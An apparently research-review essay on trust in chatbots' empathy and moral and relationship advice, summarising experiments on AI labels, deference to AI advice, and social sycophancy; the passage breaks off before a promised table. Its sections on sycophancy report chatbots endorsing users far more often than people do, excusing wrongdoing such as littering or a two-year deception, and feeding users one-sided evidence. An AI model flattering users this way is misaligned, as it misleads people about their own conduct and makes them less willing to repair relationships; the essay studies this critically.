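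The survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues covered emotional support, which is closer to personal advice. The researchers estimated how strongly trust was related to each of four impressions of the chatbot, holding the other three constant. Privacy had the strongest link, at 0.49 standard deviations of trust for each standard deviation of perceived privacy. The link was 0.26 for personalisation and 0.15 for human-likeness, which included both kinds of empathy. Perceived bias had a negative link of 0.11. The survey didn't measure competence, so it can't confirm the main result from Los Angeles, but here too, seeming human and caring was a fairly minor part of trust.

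The personalisation result may be related to the cognitive empathy result. Both concern whether a reply fits the particular person, and both seem to matter more for trust than sympathy does. This is speculative, because the survey can't show what causes trust.

Human-likeness was more strongly linked to trust in the UK and the United States than in the other five countries. The link was not significant in Spain, in Italy, or among people aged 45 and over. Kadambi's participants were young English speakers in California, so they may belong to the groups in which a human manner increases trust the most. Warmth might matter even less to older users in Spain than it did to these participants.

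### What an AI label does to an empathic message

Everyone in the Los Angeles experiment knew that the sympathy did not come from a person. To find out how much that knowledge matters, researchers have shown people the same message under different labels. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarizes the main results of this work, including a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues. In that study, people described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from either a human or an AI. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. AI-written replies made people feel more heard and better understood than human-written ones, but people rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI.

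Rubin and colleagues found the same penalty in 2025, using only AI-written replies. Readers found replies with a human label more empathetic, though less so when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. The penalty was mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This suggests one reason why affective empathy did not increase trust in the Los Angeles experiment. "It makes me sad just reading it" means less to a reader who thinks that nobody is sad, while "torn between your savings and someone you love" is accurate whoever wrote it. To test this properly, researchers would need to vary the label and the kind of empathy together and then ask about trust, because the label studies mostly measured how empathetic and supportive the messages seemed.

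Labelling a sympathetic reply as AI-written reduces its appeal but often doesn't eliminate it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read about someone's experience and compared replies to it. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate than selected human ones, even when they knew which was which. In one experiment, trained crisis responders wrote the human replies.

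Wenger and colleagues then asked participants to imagine a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep, and to choose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were always accurate. In the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. The researchers report the same general pattern across all four studies. The fourth used events from participants' own lives.

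The size of AI's advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and people rated the AI replies about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard. In the third study, the human replies came from crisis responders or were ones other raters had judged highly empathetic, and the gap was only about 0.2 points. A chatbot may therefore write a better condolence message than a student who has to write 40 of them, but not a much better one than a thoughtful friend would.

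Participants in the first two studies also thought the AI put more effort into its replies than the humans did. This fits the older finding that people apply social rules to machines they know aren't human. In the second study, replies that seemed to take more effort made people feel more heard, though the link was weaker for AI than for humans.

Most of these messages responded to events that called for comfort or congratulation, where there was little reason to disagree with the person. The wedding question is harder because the user wants sympathy but also asked whether they did something wrong. They may feel heard but still doubt the reply's verdict, or feel heard because the reply left out criticism.

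## Trust in a chatbot's moral advice

People generally say they trust an AI's moral advice less than a human's. But in experiments where they read advice and then make a judgement, they tend to move towards an AI's advice about as much as towards a human's, even when the AI gives no reasons. Nearly all of these experiments kept the chatbot's tone constant, so they are better evidence about moral advice in general than about the effect of a warm tone.

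### Whether advice changes moral judgements

Much of this research uses the trolley dilemma. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, which here means pushing the stranger. Deontological, or rule-based, advice treats some acts as wrong whatever the results, so it rules out killing the stranger. When researchers asked ChatGPT the question in several wordings in December 2022, it sometimes recommended the sacrifice and sometimes advised against it.

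Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed two of those answers to 1,269 people from an American online panel in a preregistered experiment in May 2023. In an earlier study of theirs, also from 2023, 63% of people thought pushing was right after ChatGPT recommended it, against 25% after ChatGPT advised against it. The new experiment tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for this difference. Some participants read the full answer, while others read only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then thought it right to push the stranger.

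| Adviser named | Recommendation | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the name of the adviser made a statistically significant difference.

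Every group received advice, so the experiment can't show how far each recommendation moved people from the answers they would have given without it. Most people in other studies say the stranger should not be pushed, which suggests that the recommendation to push accounted for most of the effect. The researchers also dropped anyone who couldn't correctly report who had advised them and what the advice was. That left 681 people in the "push" groups and 588 in the others, a bigger gap than random assignment would usually produce. The groups may therefore differ slightly, but hardly by enough to explain effects this large. A more serious limitation is that the dilemma was hypothetical, so changing one's answer had no real consequences.

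### Whether advice is an escape from a dilemma

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow moral advice because a dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers a way out, and then tell themselves they had good grounds for following it. The evidence for the second step comes from participants who followed advice that came with an argument. Those who thought the advice was ChatGPT's rated their adviser lower on moral authority than the others did (2.79 against 3.19, on a scale from 0 to 6) but rated the same text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers take this to mean that people who couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's authority appealed to its argument instead.

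This explanation is possible, but the experiment didn't measure distress or relief, or compare a hard dilemma with an easy one. A simpler explanation for the plausibility ratings is that people expect a computer to be logical and so read its argument more favourably from the start. Krügel and colleagues reply that this would require random assignment to have failed, but a label can change how people read a text even when assignment is random. Their better evidence that plausibility mattered little is that adding an argument raised plausibility by about two thirds of a point without leading more people to follow the advice. A later version of the paper, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might offer" an easy escape.

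*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK studies of advice on low-stakes dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers.

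The second study, with 490 people, came closer to ordinary use. Participants first gave their own answer to a dilemma, then typed questions to a chatbot called "AdviceAI". Half of them got useful replies and the other half got nonsense, such as a recommendation of daily interpretive dance for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. Everyone then got sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points. Participants who had seen the nonsense trusted the chatbot less, but there was no detectable difference in how far the two groups moved towards its advice.

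In these results, the effect doesn't seem to depend on people wanting to escape a difficult choice. A laptop sale doesn't involve an agonising choice, and people in the second study had already chosen an answer before they saw any advice. Relief may still help explain why the effect was so large in the bridge dilemma, although the two sets of experiments used different scales and can't be compared directly.

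### Deferring to advice and weighing its reasons

Landes and colleagues were more interested in a distinction from moral philosophy between deferring to advice and weighing the reasons for it. Suppose a chatbot tells the user who skipped the wedding to apologise in person. The user defers if they do it simply because the chatbot said so. But if the chatbot points out that the friend had already paid for the user's dinner, the user might see that a text message is inadequate and make up their own mind. People can also do some of both.

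Some supporters of AI moral advisers care mainly about results, and think people should defer to an adviser with better moral judgement than their own. Critics reply that someone who defers doesn't learn why the act is right, gets no practice at judging, and ends up with a view that isn't really theirs. Landes and colleagues side with the critics, and think deferring to a language model is especially unwise because the model has no commitment to the truth. They think it is safer to weigh the model's reasons, since whether a reason is good doesn't depend on who offers it.

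The third study tested whether the reasons given for advice change how much it influences people. After giving their own answer to a dilemma, 663 participants got advice to take the selfish option. The advice came with ordinary reasons, with no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, including a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" that selling for more would make the user a legend. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points in the selfish direction, and advice with ordinary reasons did not move them significantly further. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction.

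Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it if they notice nothing wrong. This is more plausible than the view that people in a dilemma will accept any advice, since participants clearly didn't readily accept the advice involving squirrels. But the study doesn't show that reasons are useless. The reported averages imply that advice with ordinary reasons moved people by about 10 points, and the study was too small to tell whether the extra 3 points were real. The reasons for selling to the highest bidder are also fairly obvious, so people may have already considered most of them. A chatbot might have more influence if its reasons included something the user had overlooked.

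If people do mostly check for obvious faults, a chatbot can influence them without earning much trust, as long as it doesn't sound foolish. Current chatbots usually meet that condition. A warm tone could make people less likely to look for faults, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Distrusting the adviser

In the first study in Myers and Everett (2025), *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 1,008 people in the UK read life-or-death dilemmas with recommendations from advisers described as either human experts or AI systems. Participants trusted the AI advisers less, although the advice was the same. They were also less willing to trust the AI advisers on other issues, and more inclined to blame someone who followed their advice.

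The type of advice mattered too. People trusted utilitarian advisers less than deontological ones when one person's death was the means of saving others, as when someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find a group in hiding. They trusted utilitarian advisers more when the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one. Much of this reflected agreement with the advice, since participants mostly favoured the utilitarian option in the side-effect cases. After the researchers allowed for agreement, participants trusted deontological advisers more in both kinds of dilemma.

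The second study, with 1,030 people, included dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one, a woman has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is lonely and stuck at home after an operation. In another, a man has to choose between donating to an effective charity abroad and helping to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. About 67% of answers to these dilemmas favoured the people close by, and 22% favoured doing the most good overall. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but this time the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' own views. So a chatbot that gives utilitarian advice on such dilemmas may lose trust mainly because most people disagree with the advice.

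People also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. When they agreed with an AI's advice, they were less confident than with a human adviser that they would agree again on another problem. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. This doubt could be a disadvantage for a chatbot, but it might also protect users who act on it when they come back with a second question.

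A chatbot's moral advice can influence people even when they trust it less. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but they still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants trusted the chatbot less when its advice was selfish, but selfish advice changed their answers more (by 22.2 points on average, compared with 14.8 for generous advice). This may be because most people started near the generous end of the scale and had more room to move towards the selfish end.

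### Ratings of the advice itself

People can be suspicious of AI advisers and still think highly of their advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In an earlier study, participants tended to find an AI's answers to moral dilemmas more virtuous and trustworthy than ordinary people's answers, according to *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024).

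Landes and colleagues cite the comparison with the columnist as evidence that language models are good at giving moral advice. The comparison shows that readers like the advice, but it is harder to tell whether the advice is good, because readers will probably give high marks for correctness to a reply that confirms what most people already think. An ethicist who takes an unpopular position for good reasons could score lower.

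People may also assume a chatbot is moral because it seems intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies of this inference, with 3,895 participants. Those who read about a more intelligent AI also expected it to be more moral. If this carries over to real conversations, performance trust could increase moral trust. For example, a user whose chatbot has fixed their spreadsheet might give its advice on friendship too much weight.

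### Tone and the seriousness of the question

Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's tone in an experiment described in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Their 447 participants came from a Chinese online panel and were mostly young, urban and well educated. Each spent about six minutes in a twenty-turn conversation with the chatbot about personal stress and how they coped with it. The chatbot was either warm and supportive, with emojis, or formal, logical and focused on the task.

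Participants then read a dilemma that involved either harm without a risk of death or a threat to people's lives. The chatbot gave a scripted recommendation either to accept some harm for a greater benefit (utilitarian) or to refuse to cause harm (deontological). Participants rated the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity, and how capable it seemed of making deliberate moral choices and feeling concern for others.

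The effect of the chatbot's tone depended on what was at stake. A warm tone didn't by itself make the chatbot seem more capable of moral feeling, nor did a formal tone make it seem more capable of moral choice. In the less serious dilemmas, people tended to see the warm chatbot as more caring and generally more trustworthy. In the life-or-death dilemmas, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral feeling and more capacity for moral choice, particularly when its advice was utilitarian. Zhang suggests that people want a careful, reasoned reply when a lot is at stake, and may take warmth as a sign of good intentions when less is.

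Most questions about friends and partners are closer to the less serious dilemmas, so this is some of the better evidence that warmth could increase trust in personal advice. It also fits the small effect of warmth that Kadambi and colleagues found in Los Angeles. But Dolan gives the direction of the differences without their size. With two tones, two levels of severity and two kinds of advice, each combination had only about 56 people, which is not many for a result that depends on how these factors interact. A question can also matter a lot to the user without being severe in the study's sense. Someone deciding whether to leave a marriage is not in a life-or-death dilemma, but might still want the formal chatbot's careful reasoning.

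Participants also saw slightly more moral feeling in the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang suggests that they read the recommendation as concern for the lives it would save. This seems to conflict with the distrust of utilitarian advisers found in Britain, but both results could be right, because a person can believe that an adviser cares and still not trust it. The studies also differed in country, in the dilemmas used and in whether a six-minute chat came first, and any of these differences could explain the apparent conflict.

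### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

People's trust in a moral adviser might depend on whether it reaches the decision they favour or on whether it appeals to things they care about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots.

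One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the three chatbots gave these replies:

- The first recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend. It matched both the participant's values and the decision those values favoured.
- The second also recommended the party, but because it would be good for the participant's reputation. It matched only the decision.
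- The third recommended staying at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending oneself. It matched only the values.

Participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the one that shared only their values 40% of the time, the one that shared both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. This suggests that they did not simply want to hear their own view repeated, since they would then have chosen the chatbot that shared both most often. Other research, however, including experiments on advice about conflicts, has found that people favour replies that agree with them.

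Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative perspective as long as it starts from what they care about. But some participants may have picked the third chatbot because they agreed with it. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, not from what participants thought should be done in each case. A person can value caring for others and still think that this particular party isn't worth a bad presentation. The third chatbot's replies may also have sounded more balanced, because they used a concern for others to defend a choice that looked selfish.

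When participants chose chatbots for new tasks without seeing what each would say, the chatbot that shared only their values lost its lead, and no chatbot was a clear favourite. Participants could now also refuse all three, and did so 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message to a friend, and 38% when the chatbot would act on their behalf. They were more willing to ask a chatbot for advice, such as how to respond to an apology, than to let it act for them. The advice and action tasks were otherwise the same, so they can be compared fairly directly, but the drafting task used different situations.

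People whose questionnaires showed stronger priorities among the competing values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts. This result was exploratory, but it fits Krügel and colleagues' view that people with firm moral convictions are less dependent on chatbots. However, Park and colleagues tested only the choice of adviser, not whether people resist advice once they have seen it.

### Who asks for moral advice

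*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) found that Americans who were more religious asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though religious leaders have warned against it. In two preregistered surveys of 695 Americans in 2025, asking for this advice correlated with how often people prayed and attended services (0.31 and 0.33) and with how religious they considered themselves (0.21 and 0.27). These correlations remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

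The main reason seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice in general. How often someone consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI, accounted for most of the link. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a smaller part. This suggests that these people use chatbots in addition to other moral advisers, not as a replacement. That is mildly reassuring, because someone who also asks friends may hear a different view. However, the surveys can't establish causation.

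The second survey also measured anthropomorphism. Religious people were somewhat more likely to see chatbots as human-like, and this accounted for about a quarter of the link when the researchers considered it alone. When they included the other explanations, its separate contribution was close to zero. Anthropomorphism may still matter, because people who saw chatbots as more human-like were also much more likely to see them as moral authorities. If seeming human is part of what makes a chatbot seem like an authority, holding authority constant would hide the effect. A survey can't settle this, but an experiment could, by making the same moral adviser seem more or less human.

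## Relationship advice that takes the user's side

In an experiment on family disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately. Taking the user's side had a large effect on people's judgements of their own behaviour, while a warm tone had no detectable effect. Tone did affect trust, but that result is easy to misread.

Researchers use the term "social sycophancy" for a chatbot's affirming someone's actions, perspective or self-image more than is warranted, to distinguish it from agreement with a factual claim. Cheng and colleagues measured how common it was before studying its effects.

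### How often chatbots side with the user

The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. GPT-4o then sorted the replies by whether they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, rejected it, or did neither. Among replies that took a clear stand, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for people. The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, is roughly this gap in percentage points; in relative terms, the models were more than twice as likely to endorse the user.

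The headline figure leaves out replies that took no clear stand, though, and these made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. In the full counts in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the most consistent source of the gap was that chatbots rarely told users they were wrong. The models openly disapproved in only 2% to 7% of all their replies, compared with 19% for people. Open endorsement differed less consistently, at 11% to 40% for the models and 12% for people, and two of the smaller models endorsed users about as often as people did.

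The second test used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models had to answer with one of the forum's two verdicts, and on average they cleared the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. GPT-4o cleared this person and called their intention to clean up "commendable". When the models could write freely, they sided with posters in 56% of cases.

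A model that tossed a coin would have scored 50% on this test, because every post in it was one where the crowd had condemned the poster. The 51% therefore shows that the models often disagreed with Reddit in the user's favour, but it can't tell flattery apart from poor judgement. A better test is to tell the same dispute from the other person's side and see whether the model changes its mind. ELEPHANT, a set of measures for social sycophancy, includes this idea. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists its four parts:

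- validation, or affirming the user's perspective or behaviour
- indirectness, or softening criticism and guidance
- framing, or accepting the user's description of the situation without question
- moral sycophancy, or taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is

A chatbot that tells both the bride and the absent friend that they were right would score high on the last of these. Indirectness is more debatable. The honest but warm wedding reply from the beginning might count as indirect because it softens its criticism, although it gives the same verdict as the blunt reply. A high indirectness score can thus reflect tone as well as content.

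For the third test, Cheng and colleagues collected 6,560 single sentences about possibly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of replies that took a clear stand, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The test had no human replies for comparison. Some sentences are also hard to interpret without context, such as one from a person who told a friend a secret because she begged to know.

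Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to Science in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the comparison between chatbots and humans. Meng argues that popular comments from strangers may not resemble what people hear in ordinary life, since humans flatter one another too. Meng seems right about this, since a close friend might well tell the user that missing the wedding was fine. In their published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline fits, because people use chatbots as advisers, assistants and neutral outsiders, sometimes all at once. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online raters. It is still unclear whether chatbots flatter more than friends do.

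### Three experiments on disputes

The experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States, with an average age of 38. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. The crowd had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, the user announces a pregnancy to their parents at Christmas, in the home of a brother whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. She hears the news and cries for the rest of the holiday.

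Participants read a reply saying that they either were or were not in the wrong. They wrote a message to the other person, then rated how right they felt, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things, and what they thought of the adviser. Study 2a (804 people) also varied the reply's tone. In study 2b (801 people), every reply had a neutral tone, and the researchers told participants that it came from either a person or an AI, though an AI had written all of them.

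In study 3, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers selected people who remembered something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or not telling a partner about going to an ex's art show. They instructed the model to regard the user's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite and empathic in both cases.

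The table shows how much ratings changed when the adviser took the user's side instead of finding them in the wrong. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7, and all the others ran from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Study 2a, neutral tone | Study 2a, warm tone | Study 2b, human or AI label | Study 3, real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
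| Moral trust | +0.61 | −0.02 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.09 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.26 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgements were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because participants knew much more about their own disputes and had already partly made up their minds. People who spent eight turns with an agreeing chatbot still felt about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to make amends, than those who spent eight turns with a disagreeing one. In the imagined disputes, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

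These numbers don't show how the effects of agreement compare with those of balanced advice or no advice. The researchers told the critical chatbot in study 3 to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though they had deliberately chosen situations where a fair-minded person could take either side. The study thus compared two one-sided advisers, and some of the difference may come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. Some of the difference in trust may also come from people losing trust in a chatbot that spent eight turns insisting they were wrong about a party invitation.

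Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. They also gave the conversations from study 3 to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users at rates much closer to the agreeing chatbot's than the critical one's. This suggests the agreeing chatbot was fairly realistic but the critical one was not. All participants were American, so the results may also depend on American ideas about when someone owes an apology.

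### Whether a warm tone makes agreement more powerful

A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how strongly agreement affected either. The study could have missed a modest effect, since the confidence interval includes a warm tone weakening or strengthening the effect of agreement on how right people felt by up to about half a point. But agreement changed that rating by about two points with or without a warm tone.

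The published article reports a significant interaction between tone and agreement only for moral trust. Agreement increased moral trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral, but hardly at all when it was warm. The article gives coefficients of 0.61 for agreement and −0.57 for the interaction. The researchers' averages fit a coding in which a neutral tone and a critical verdict each count as 0, and a warm tone and an agreeing verdict each count as 1. Under that coding, the effect of agreement is 0.61 in a neutral tone and 0.61 − 0.57 = 0.04 in a warm tone.

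The exact interaction coefficient for moral trust is slightly uncertain. The article reports −0.57, but the preprint's table gives −0.63 and lists −0.57, with the same confidence interval as the article's, for people's intention to return. The article may have taken its figure from the wrong row. The preprint's averages fit −0.63 better, so the table above shows −0.02, but either coefficient leads to the same conclusion.

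People had less moral trust in the neutral, critical reply than in any other kind. Based on the preprint's coefficients, trust was 0.61 points higher for the neutral, agreeing reply, 0.41 higher for the warm, critical one and 0.39 higher for the warm, agreeing one. The differences among these three are small enough that they could be due to chance, so they don't show that people see through warm flattery.

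Some of the cold criticism was also harsher in content. In the pregnancy dispute, the cold version called the user's actions "poorly thought out" and said such insensitivity was probably why the sister-in-law didn't feel close to the family. The warm version left out the remark about the family and ended by saying the user would handle things better next time. Most people would find the warm adviser more considerate, which by itself raises the moral trust score.

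This is fairly good news for chatbot designers, because it suggests that a chatbot can tell users they were wrong without losing much moral trust if it does so kindly. It also gives little support to the idea that flattery does more harm when a chatbot seems caring. But participants read a single reply about a stranger's dispute, so the study provides little evidence about people who have confided in the same friendly chatbot for months. Training a model to be warmer can also make it agree with users more, so a warm tone and agreement may go together in real chatbots.

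### Trusting a person more than an AI

The labels in study 2b had a large effect on trust. People who thought a human had written the reply rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust, and were more inclined to come back for advice. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and the reply's agreement with them had about the same effect under either label.

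This resembles the experiments on moral dilemmas, in which people often trusted an AI adviser less but moved towards its advice about as much. In both studies 2a and 2b, something about the reply changed moral trust without detectably changing how much the reply influenced users' judgements. Ratings of moral trust therefore seem to be a poor guide to how far a reply will sway someone, at least when it tells them whether they were in the right. Labelling advice as AI-written might make people more sceptical of the adviser without much reducing the advice's influence on them.

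### Why agreement persuades

One likely reason is that a chatbot that agrees with the user rarely considers the other person's point of view. In study 3, the agreeing chatbot did this in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the critical chatbot did it much more often. In the wedding example, a chatbot could accurately mention the price of the flights, the user's savings and the stress of deciding, but never ask how the bride felt when she found out a week before. Cheng and colleagues suggest that leaving out the other person's view keeps the user's attention on themselves, which earlier research has linked to less willingness to make amends.

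The explanation is plausible, but the comparison was exploratory. The chatbot that ignored the other person also told users they were right, so the study can't show which behavior mattered. Researchers could find out by testing a chatbot that takes the user's side but also describes the other person's feelings.

Users may also mistake agreement for an impartial judgement. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that the models seldom said outright that the user was right and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

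According to Stanford, participants considered the agreeing and critical chatbots equally objective. The preprint's version of this finding is weaker. In written comments, 7% of people in the agreeing group and 8% in the critical group described the chatbot as objective or unbiased, and most people didn't mention the subject. In study 2b, the more objective people considered the adviser, the more its agreement raised their sense of being right and lowered their willingness to repair. However, the causation could be reversed, because people who like a verdict may then decide that the adviser was objective.

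People also tend to judge disputes in their own favour even without a chatbot's influence. In experiments from the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same file about a traffic accident and assigned each of them to act for either the injured party or the defendant. Those acting for the injured party predicted that the judge would award more money.

Cheng and colleagues mention two related findings. People enjoy thinking of themselves as generous and upright, which gives them a reason to seek out anyone who confirms it. They also consider an algorithm fairer and more trustworthy when its decision benefits them. If so, people trust an agreeing chatbot partly because it takes their side, whatever the quality of its advice.

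Even people with nothing at stake tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews research on this "positive test strategy", in which people look for things that would be true if their current guess were right. A person who suspects that caffeine is unhealthy searches for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and finds many risks. Likewise, a user who asks "Was it reasonable to skip the wedding when the flights cost that much?" directs the chatbot to the cost of the flights, which is a reason for skipping it.

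### How much agreement should count for

Suppose the user who missed the wedding is 60% sure they did nothing wrong, and the chatbot agrees. Its agreement should raise their confidence less if it also often agrees with people who are in the wrong.

A hypothetical chatbot sides with 90% of users who are in the right and 30% of users who are in the wrong, so it is three times as likely to agree with a user who is right. If 100 users are each 60% sure they are in the right, and their confidence is accurate, 60 are in the right and the chatbot sides with 54 of them. It also sides with 12 of the 40 who are in the wrong. Of the 66 users it sides with, 54 are in the right, or about 82%. The same result can be calculated using odds: 60% is 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by three gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

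If a chatbot agrees with everyone, all 100 people hear agreement. Since 60 of them are in the right, each should stay 60% confident that they are. The chatbot's reply may be word for word the same as the more discerning chatbot's. A user who mistakes it for that one will become 82% confident, which is 22 points too high. If they ask twice more and count each answer as new evidence, they will reach 98%.

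The Reddit test gives a rough idea of how much agreement from the models of 2025 should have raised a user's confidence. If the crowd's verdicts were correct, the models sided with 51% of users who were in the wrong. Even if they sided with every user who was in the right, their agreement was only about twice as likely for a user in the right as for one in the wrong. A user who was 60% sure of being in the right should therefore have become at most about 75% sure after a model agreed.

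Criticism from an agreeable chatbot, however, can be very informative. If a chatbot sides with 99% of users who are in the right and 90% of those who are in the wrong, its agreement is very weak evidence that a user is right. But it criticises users in the wrong ten times as often as users in the right, so a critical reply should lower a user's confidence of being in the right from 60% to about 13%.

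### When a chatbot selects the evidence

Batista and Griffiths analysed a subtler case, in which the chatbot supplies evidence rather than a verdict. In their model, a user starts with some information, d₀, and considers several hypotheses, each with a probability p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it.

An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and reply with evidence that reflects how things really are. Over many replies, a rational user would come to favour whichever hypothesis fits the truth best. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence from p(d | h*), meaning the things one would expect to see if the user's guess were correct. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule to the new evidence, d₁, in the usual way:

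p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁ | d₀)

The last term is how likely the user thought this evidence was before seeing it, averaged over all the hypotheses. Users pick their guesses in proportion to the probabilities used in that average, and the chatbot matches its evidence to the guesses, so each piece of evidence appears with exactly the probability given by this term. The term therefore cancels in the average across users, which leaves p(h | d₀), the probability they started with, so they have learned nothing as a group.

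Individual users become more certain because the evidence keeps supporting whatever they guessed first. Imagine 100 people who are all 60% sure that they acted rightly. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that they were right, and 40 that they were wrong. After a long conversation, the 60 are nearly certain that they were right and the 40 nearly certain that they were wrong. The average is still 60%, but everyone has become more certain without any new grounds. In real disputes, presumably more than 60 would start by saying that they were right.

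For the argument to hold, users only have to believe that the chatbot isn't selecting its evidence to suit them. They don't have to be vain or gullible, and the evidence can be true, as it was in the one-sided wedding reply about flights and savings.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, players stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. If a player guessed "increases by two", the chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which contradicts it but still obeys the real rule. The table shows the results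 for four versions of the chatbot.

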